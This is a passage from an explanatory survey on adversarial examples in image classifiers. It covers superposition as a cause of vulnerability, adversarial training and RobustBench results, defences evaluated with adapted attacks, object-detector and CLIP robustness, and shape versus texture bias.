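In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They first changed the amount of superposition across 30 models by varying how often each feature appeared, from always to a tenth of the time. The models trained on rarer features stored more of them per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack.

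The researchers then changed robustness and measured superposition. They trained new models on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these models stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models did, and they were harder to attack. Mean interference, measured from the matrices $W^\top W$, was about twice as high in the non-robust models as in the robust ones.

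The first intervention also changes the data, so the models face attacks on different kinds of input. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because rarer features leave fewer units active to carry an attack. The second intervention keeps the data the same, but training on attacks could improve robustness in other ways, and the robust models were often harder to attack than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Vulnerability also dipped when the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

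### Looking for superposition in real networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real image classifier, so researchers can't count them. Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. They trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild the networks' activations from a fixed number of active features. The more robust the network, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations.

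This is indirect evidence of reduced superposition. A layer with more overlapping features should be harder to rebuild from a few of them, but a layer can also become easier to rebuild for other reasons. For example, a layer might have 16 features at right angles, all active in every picture, while the autoencoder can use only eight. If training removed half the features, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly, even though there was no superposition before or after. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another change that would lower the reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues think the lack of tests for such alternatives limits what the experiment shows about features and interference.

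Attacked pictures also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average number of active features rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 after PGD, as one would expect if attacks work by slightly activating many features. However, Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase could also arise because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary pictures and needs more features to describe any unfamiliar input.

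Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a more complicated result. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four features with equal shares count as 4. If one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, $F$, by the number of units gives the measure of superposition. When Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to autoencoders trained on toy models, its values correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights.

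Adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original value on two-class tasks, but often lowered it, by up to 60%, on ten-class tasks. The increases suggest that networks don't become robust only by reducing superposition, which should always lower the number. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper ones gained many.

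The results of Bereska and colleagues contradict the claim that a network must store fewer features to become robust. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the results also contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. But a network could store more features and still be harder to attack, for example by arranging them so that the features an attacker can easily activate don't interfere with the decision. The effective number of features doesn't measure the angles between features. It also depends on how well the autoencoder has found the network's real features, a difficulty Gorton and Lewis also faced.

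### Predicting an attack from the angles

Stevinson and colleagues avoided the problem of finding features by studying the directions a network uses to compute its class scores, which are the rows of its last weight matrix. They started with an artificial task in which every input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. This rule gives the true class even after an attack, so nobody has to judge whether a person would still recognize the picture.

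The network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ for each class. With more classes than dimensions, the class directions $w_c$ must overlap. To make the network choose class $t$ instead of class $s$, an attacker needs to raise $z_t - z_s$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e\delta = g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

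If $\delta$ has length at most $\varepsilon$, the dot product $g \cdot \delta$ can't exceed $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert$, and it reaches that value only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon\, \frac{W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^\top (w_t - w_s) \rVert}$$

The best attack changes each input $i$ in proportion to $v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which that input moves $h$. In the trained networks, evidence for a class moved $h$ in roughly the direction the network used to detect that class. The best attack therefore also changes evidence for unrelated classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with $w_t - w_s$.

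Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. The network both writes and reads the classes along the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. Suppose the input contains evidence of 0.4, 0.5 and 0 for the three classes. Then $h = (0.4, 0.5)$, and the network correctly chooses the second class. The best attack of length 0.08 in favour of the first class changes the evidence to 0.44, 0.46 and 0.057. The second class still has the most evidence, but the evidence for the third class moves $h$ from $(0.44, 0.46)$ to $(0.48, 0.42)$, so the network chooses the first.

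If the three directions had been at right angles, the best attack of the same length would have left the evidence for the third class unchanged and changed the evidence for the first and second to about 0.457 and 0.443. The network would again have chosen the first class, but correctly, because there would have been more evidence for it.

In the experiments, PGD found perturbations close in direction to the predicted ones. The average cosine between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

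The high cosines are weak evidence that the overlap causes the vulnerability. The network is linear and PGD follows the gradient, so PGD should find something close to the best linear perturbation whether or not the directions overlap. (A version with a nonlinear last step gave almost the same cosines.) Attacks failed completely without compression, which is much better evidence.

Another experiment helps separate the effect of compression from the effect of the number of classes. The table shows the percentage of inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

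| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes alone can't explain the fall in accuracy. The network with ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2% accuracy, while the one with six classes in two dimensions kept only 31.0%, so crowding evidently matters. Adding classes could also make attacks easier even without overlap, because two classes are then more likely to have nearly equal evidence.

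### Why an attack might work on another network

Two networks can store their features along completely different axes and still be vulnerable to the same attack, provided the angles between the features are the same. Suppose the second network is a rotated copy of the first, so that an orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns $W_e$ into $QW_e$ and each $w_c$ into $Qw_c$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix, the best attack on the second network points along

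$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

which is the same direction as before.

Separately trained networks will have similar angles between features only if something in the data favours one arrangement. Elhage and colleagues found such an influence in their toy models. Features that often occurred together tended to be at right angles, where they couldn't interfere, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

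Stevinson and colleagues varied how evidence for different classes appeared together, and measured how often attacks transferred between networks that started from different random weights. When evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence appeared in fixed pairs of classes, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to appear together, there was almost no freedom in how to arrange them, and 98% transferred. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks' sets of angles rose from 0.18 to 0.47 to 0.92 across the same three conditions.

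This gives a concrete reason why attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data. If networks trained by different methods arrange the same features differently, it may also help explain why Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between them.

Stevinson and colleagues compared how image classifiers arrange their classes, but not how often attacks transfer between them. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly in every run, with cats close to dogs, for example. When the researchers started with a network already trained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but the arrangement differed randomly between runs. It would be useful to test whether attacks transfer less well between those networks, as they should if shared angles in the last layer are the main reason for transfer.

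### What happened in vision transformers

To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. They recorded how much each perturbation pushed the picture towards each class, and compared this with the interference they expected from the angles between the class directions. They left out the original and target classes, since any successful attack would affect those two. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score.

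The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, with no colour value changed by more than 2/255. The first column is the number of dimensions in the bottleneck, and the second is the correlation between the expected and measured effects on the other eight classes. The last three columns are percentage accuracies. "Corrupted" pictures contain ordinary disturbances such as blur, noise and fog.

| Dimensions | Correlation | Ordinary pictures | Attacked pictures | Corrupted pictures |
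|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

The correlation was high with a narrow bottleneck and fell to 0.16 when the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes. It also fell, from 0.80 to 0.33, in ResNet-50s, which stayed at least 94% accurate throughout, so poor accuracy in the narrowest networks doesn't explain the drop.

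However, some of the correlation follows from the geometry. In two dimensions, any movement of $h$ that favours the target over the original class is within 90 degrees of $w_t - w_s$, so its effects on the other classes will usually resemble the prediction. In ten dimensions, $h$ can move in many more directions, and the expected effects on the other classes are much smaller. The correlation shows that the angles influence which other scores change during an attack, but not that those changes made the attack easier.

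Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten brought the class directions much closer to right angles, reducing the mean absolute cosine from about 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy on attacked pictures rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The share of originally correct classifications that the attack overturned also rose, from 80% to 85%. These results suggest that interference between the classes is not the main weakness, since reducing it should otherwise have made the networks much more robust.

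Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that compression doesn't simply make networks worse at everything, since accuracy on corrupted pictures rose along with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changed. That is a fair reading, but the figures also show that something other than overlap between the class directions made the wide networks vulnerable. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers, which widening the last layer would not affect, or something else.

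A network can also compress its features without an explicit bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, tends to concentrate activations in fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 units in the relevant layer and counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced that number from 29 to 6. The correlation between expected and measured effects was only 0.14 at 0.1, the setting they used in their other experiments, but rose to 0.79 at 2.0. They suggest that standard training techniques might unintentionally create vulnerabilities. The experiment supports the link between compression and the form of an attack, but they didn't report whether networks with more weight decay were easier to attack.

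In the artificial task, adversarial examples appeared with compression and disappeared without it, which shows that superposition is sufficient to create them. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues consider it unresolved whether deep networks in general need superposition to be vulnerable, and how often it is the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s is an older counterexample to the idea that superposition is necessary. It was easy to attack even though it has no hidden layer in which features could share directions.

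### Fragile patterns or shared directions?

According to Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's fragility depends on the photographs and the permitted changes, so a fragile feature is fragile in every network that uses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with directions that affect the decision.

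The two explanations therefore predict different results for a network wide enough to give every feature its own direction. If interference is the main cause, that network should be much harder to attack. But in the earlier example of dogs and cats, the fur measurement is fragile because photographs differ so little along it. Storing fur and ears at right angles wouldn't change that, and a network trained for accuracy would still rely on fur. Researchers can test these predictions in toy models, but in an image classifier they would first need to identify the features in every layer.

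The explanations also differ on what a perturbation contains. A perturbation that reverses fragile patterns should contain real evidence of the target class, while one that exploits interference should contain small amounts of many features unrelated to the target. The wrong-label experiments seem to support the fragile-pattern explanation, because networks learned to recognize ordinary photographs from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the networks learned something useful from the perturbations because these contained interfering combinations of useful features.

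That suggestion needs more detail, since a network that learned to associate cats with an arbitrary mixture of other features wouldn't necessarily recognize a real cat. In the example with 200 overlapping features, interference accounted for most of the best attack's effect, but the attack also raised the target's own activation by 0.58, ten times as much as any other. A second network could learn from that part of the perturbation, which might explain how it recognizes real cats. The same part might also explain the recognizable shapes in Menn and colleagues' averaged perturbations, if the interference differed between networks and cancelled out.

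Some adversarial examples may exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights, without involving real evidence of the class or a systematic pattern of interference. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use fragile features. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network but not others trained on the same photographs, could be bugs of this kind.

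Fragile patterns can also contribute to superposition, because a network that learns them has more features to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of feature rarity he tested. The ordinary models kept all 100 at the two levels where features were rarest. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features, which leaves fewer to fit into the same space.

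The result shows how both explanations could be true of the same network, but Elimadi's setup made this result very likely. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, which the strong features largely determined. That limit was about five times the full value of a weak feature, so an attack could easily outweigh any weak feature the model kept. The models also only had to reconstruct their inputs, so "non-robust" here means faint, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define it by whether a feature still predicts the class under attack. Elimadi proposes using sparse autoencoders to look for the same effect in real networks, where fragile features may be useful enough that dropping them hurts performance.

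## Training models to learn sturdier features

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence for image classifiers. During training, an attack such as PGD alters images to mislead the network, and the network learns from the altered images. When Elimadi trained his toy models this way, they stopped storing their weakest features.

### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the most damaging version of each picture within the budget:

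$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network. The maximum is the attacker's task and the minimum is the trainer's. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe how each training step alternates between the two:

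1. Take a batch of labelled pictures (256 in their experiments).
2. Keep the weights fixed and use PGD to find a damaging perturbation for each picture.
3. Keep the perturbed pictures fixed and compute the slope of their average loss with respect to every weight.
4. Move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Since the weights have changed by the time a picture comes up again, PGD computes a new perturbation for it each time.

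Suppose a classifier has one input for ears and one for fur, both positive for dogs and negative for cats. It multiplies ears by 1 and fur by 5, adds the results and answers "dog" if the score is positive. A dog with the values (1, 0.1) scores 1.5. An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 turns these values into (0.8, −0.1) and lowers the score to 0.3. If the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$ for a score of $z$ and the step size is 1, an ordinary training step on the original values changes the weights to 1.18 for ears and 5.02 for fur. An adversarial step, which uses the altered values, changes them to 1.34 and 4.96. The fur weight falls because the attack has made the dog's fur value negative, like a cat's. Further adversarial steps would keep reducing that weight until the classifier relied on ears.

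### Recognizable features

An adversarially trained network should give similar representations to pictures that differ only slightly. Goodwin and colleagues write this as a condition on the network's last layer before the logits, $h$:

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 < \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert < C\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is a constant. Ordinary networks violate this badly. Sabour and colleagues made one photograph's representation nearly match that of an unrelated photograph without visibly changing its pixels. In a robust network, the same match requires a large change to the picture, so two pictures with similar representations usually look similar as well.

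Goodwin and colleagues summarize several consequences that Engstrom, Ilyas and others had described by 2019. Feature visualizations of an adversarially trained network show recognizable patterns. A targeted PGD attack with a large budget on such a network adds visible features of the target class to the picture, whereas the same attack on an ordinary network mostly adds what looks like noise. PGD only follows the slope of the loss, so the slopes in a robust network must trace parts of objects. Feature visualizations of ordinary networks are noisy for the same reason, since a search for a strongly activating image will use fragile patterns if the network responds to them.

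Goodwin and colleagues found similar features in networks that they trained with a faster method, but they judged the pictures by eye. Later tests with people provide more objective support. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, cite a 2023 experiment in which adversarial images misled people more easily if the attacked network had been trained to be robust. In an earlier experiment, images made for ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. The 2023 result suggests that robust networks depend more on features that people also use. It fits with Gorton and Lewis's finding that sparse autoencoders rebuild robust networks' activations more accurately, although neither result shows that networks and people see in the same way.

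### Current robust accuracy

The main public record of these defences is RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the smallest successful perturbation, and a black-box attack that uses only the network's scores. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended networks and found that the published figures were often over 10 points too high.

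The table shows the best results for four common tests. The CIFAR figures come from RobustBench, whose main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings date from April 2026. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
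| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | AutoAttack and one further attack |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack |

An ordinary network on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of untouched pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 46% they measured with PGD. The best network's accuracy under AutoAttack is almost 30 points higher, but an attacker can still make it misclassify more than a quarter of the pictures. ImageNet is not necessarily easier to defend than CIFAR-100, since the changes attackers are allowed to make to its pictures are only half as large.

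### Testing a defence with an attack designed for it

The ImageNet figure may be too high because that network uses MeanSparse, a 2024 defence whose robustness AutoAttack has overestimated on other datasets. MeanSparse is applied after adversarial training and replaces activations close to a feature's average with the average itself. For example, if a feature averages 2 and the defence replaces every value within 0.3 of that, an attack that raises the activation from 2 to 2.2 has no effect on later layers.

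This also makes the network harder to attack for a less useful reason. The output is flat between 1.7 and 2.3, so its slope there is zero and PGD gets no indication that raising the activation further would help. An attacker who knows about the defence can get around this by using the real network to compute the answer but replacing the flat step with a smooth approximation when computing slopes. RobustBench reports the results of such an adapted attack:

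| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In the first row, an apparent gain of 1.6 points became a loss of 0.6. The other two networks also went from an apparent gain to a loss (the CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench). These results remove the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but they don't prove that it is harmful, because the differences are small and the networks with and without it did not all face the same attacks. Bunzel ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and therefore still lists MeanSparse as the most robust on all four tests.

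The problem predates MeanSparse. A 2021 defence that added a differential-equation layer to a robust network kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Perturbations computed for the original network reduced this to 64.20%, below the original network's own 66.56%. The added layer had evidently made the gradients harder to use without removing the weakness.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to limit such errors by excluding defences that make random choices, run their own search while classifying, or have gradients that are generally zero. These properties often obstruct gradient attacks without making the network much more robust. The benchmark also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular defence, and ranks each network by its lowest known accuracy under attack.

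### Larger networks and more pictures

The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether greater scale could solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. The pictures came from seven versions of image generators, whose quality varied widely. For a given quality, they modelled the loss as

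$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In the full model, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the pictures.

The study also estimated how best to divide computation between a larger network and more pictures. With one of the better generators, the best use of ten times as much computation was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many pictures. With the worst generator, it was a network 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as many pictures, since additional poor pictures help less. Using these estimates, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. They then trained a larger network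 on 300 million pictures, which produced the 73.71% result.

Scaling this approach much further looks impractical. The model predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for the record network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 2024-era GPUs. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and a better training method or architecture could change the estimate.

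Human performance also seems to level off at around 90%. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people pictures that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that about 10% of all the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to people. The leaderboard still counts a new answer for such a picture as an error, even though the picture's true class has changed. A score of 90% would therefore about match human performance, which puts the best network about 16 points below humans and 26 points below a perfect score.

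The 2024 network still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. Bunzel notes that the newest network in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing later progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger networks are generally more robust on ImageNet too, but larger language models are not consistently more robust.

### The cost in computation and ordinary accuracy

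Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training is slow. When Goodwin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two GPUs, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 1.2 hours and training with seven PGD steps took 9.1 hours. On their much larger set of ImageNet pictures, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours.

Training with one attack step from a random starting point within the budget reduced these times to 2.9 and 39.8 hours. The random start matters because networks trained with Goodfellow and colleagues' original one-step attack had remained vulnerable to PGD. Goodwin and colleagues' faster method is a reasonable compromise but not a full substitute for seven-step training. Its networks were more accurate than the seven-step ones under small perturbations and less accurate under large ones.

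The loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is harder to measure because it depends on which networks are compared. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust networks were on average 3.5 points less accurate if trained for the Euclidean budget and 7.6 points less accurate if trained for the maximum-norm budget. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. For about half of the networks, Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the baseline. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14.0 points. All the ImageNet comparisons used exact matches, so the ImageNet figure is probably the most reliable.

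The record CIFAR-10 network is 1.1 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the ordinary network on the same leaderboard, but it is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures. The gap is closer to 6 points when measured against the best ordinary result in Bunzel's comparison, which is 99.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who conclude that it is. This could happen if fragile patterns such as fur are real evidence of the class, as in the earlier dog and cat example, because a network that ignores them has less evidence to use.

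Part of the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, however, seems to come from a shortage of training pictures. RobustBench lists two networks that used the same 2024 training method. The one trained without synthetic pictures scored 85.31% on ordinary pictures and 57.09% under attack. The other was trained on an additional 20 million synthetic pictures and scored 92.16% and 67.73%, despite having fewer layers. The extra pictures might also have improved an ordinary network, so this comparison doesn't show that enough data would remove the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy.

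The conflict between robustness and accuracy may also come partly from how robustness is defined. Bunzel also cites Pang and colleagues (2022), who argue that a better definition could reconcile the two. Bartoldson and colleagues' altered horse shows the problem. If a perturbation within the budget really makes a horse look like another animal, a network trained to label the picture "horse" anyway will learn to ignore evidence it needs to recognize ordinary pictures of that animal.

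Trainers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES, a training loss that adds the error on the ordinary picture to a penalty for giving a different answer on the attacked version. They weighted the penalty by 5, and a smaller weight would favour ordinary accuracy. Another option is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one, as MixedNUTS does. It scores 95.19% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.71% under attack.

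### Protection against other kinds of change

Adversarial training, which trains a network against small pixel changes, can make it worse at handling other disturbances. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since they found that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

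An attacker can also choose the kind of change that a particular network handles worst. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 networks, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was lower than random guessing would give. The test is severe because a single attack that a network has not learned to resist can ruin its score.

Pasting an object into a picture usually changes pixels by far more than the limits used in training. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.7. Changing each value in an 8 by 8 patch by 0.5 produces a length of about 6.9, and each of those changes is about 16 times the permitted maximum. PGD therefore cannot add a baseball to a picture of a whale within those limits.

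There is also no reason to expect adversarial training to remove the weakness behind that error. Red stitching is a visible feature that a change of 8/255 can't convincingly add or remove, so a robust network can keep using it as evidence for a shark. To protect against pasted objects, a trainer would have to include them among the permitted changes in the inner maximum, for example by pasting balls into photographs of whales and keeping the label "whale". The network might then learn to ignore balls, but it could still respond to other objects that the trainer hadn't included.

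Experiments on object detectors show how far protection against one pixel attack carries over to others. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) further trained a YOLOv3 detector on pictures altered by several attacks. EBAD is meant to change the detector's labels for objects. OSFD disrupts the detector's features, so the detector may miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every picture to make the detector report nonexistent objects.

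The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for locating and naming objects. The first column shows which pictures the researchers used for the extra training. They used the strongest version of EBAD, which visibly distorts the pictures.

| Additional training | Ordinary pictures | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
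| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training the detector on one attack gave it some protection against the others, but usually much less than training on those attacks directly. Training on a mix of OSFD and EBAD brought the detector within about a point of the best result against each, but lowered its score on ordinary pictures by 2.8 points. The mix may have worked well because the two attacks disrupt different parts of the detector's task.

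These scores may overstate the protection. Winter and colleagues prepared a fixed set of altered training pictures, whereas PGD-based adversarial training computes new perturbations as the weights change. If the test perturbations were also designed for the original detector, an attacker could probably do more damage by recomputing them for the defended detector. Winter and colleagues left out patches because patches are meant to be visible, so their measures for comparing pixel changes don't apply.

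Choosing a newer detector helped without any adversarial training, at least against attacks made on other models. OSFD perturbations computed for YOLOv3 reduced the score of DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to DINOv2, by 27.3%. They reduced the scores of the other six detectors, including YOLOv3, by at least 84%. One of those six also used a transformer to compute its features, so transformers aren't automatically safe. When Winter and colleagues computed the perturbations for that detector instead, DINO's score fell by 40.2%.

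### Robust encoders for multimodal models

The same approach can strengthen an image encoder such as CLIP. A trainer can start with a copy of the encoder and teach it to give attacked pictures the vectors that the original encoder gives the untouched ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\,\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \lVert \phi_\theta(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

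Here $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi_\theta$ is the copy. This adversarial fine-tuning requires no labels and directly targets attacks that make one picture's representation match another's. It also keeps the vectors for ordinary pictures close to the ones a language model has already learned to use.

A multimodal model that takes its image vectors from the new encoder should therefore get some of the protection, even if nobody retrains the language model. How much it gets depends on which vectors the training protects. LLaVA, for example, uses the vectors for individual tiles, which could still change if training stabilized only the vector that summarizes the whole picture. Protection may also fail against pixel changes larger than those used in training, and the attacks that Jia and colleagues used on commercial models in 2026 changed pixel values by up to 16/255.

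The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than $10^{21}$ operations to reach 74% on tiny pictures in ten classes, and they cite researchers who doubt that it is practical to make large multimodal models robust in this way. Even if the training succeeded, the handwritten "iPod" note would still work, because the new encoder is trained to reproduce the original's vectors, including its response to written words.

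## Comparing model features with human and animal vision

Adversarially trained networks seem to use features closer to those that people use, but this doesn't settle whether only machines use brittle features. People and networks might respond to the same features but weight them differently, or one might respond to patterns that mean nothing to the other. Researchers have tested this by showing the same pictures to networks, people and a monkey.

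### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested whether networks recognize objects mainly by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the fine patterns of another. When one of their pictures combined the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

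The full test had 1,280 such pictures in 16 broad categories, made from objects and textures that all four tested networks had classified correctly on their own. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise that limits further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two categories in the picture:

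$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50 scored 22.1% and GoogLeNet 31.2%. AlexNet, the most shape-based of the four networks, scored 42.9%.

The architecture doesn't make this preference inevitable. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. It also became more accurate on images with most kinds of distortion, though not blur. Ordinary ImageNet training does little to make a network learn overall shape. A network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary photographs. A network of the same design reached only 10% on the retextured photographs, even after training on them.

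### Removing one cue at a time

The cat with elephant skin shows which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. In an ordinary photograph the two agree, so a network might depend on either. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that style transfer strengthens the texture signal by spreading it over the background, and that it carries over colours and bits of outline from the texture image. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

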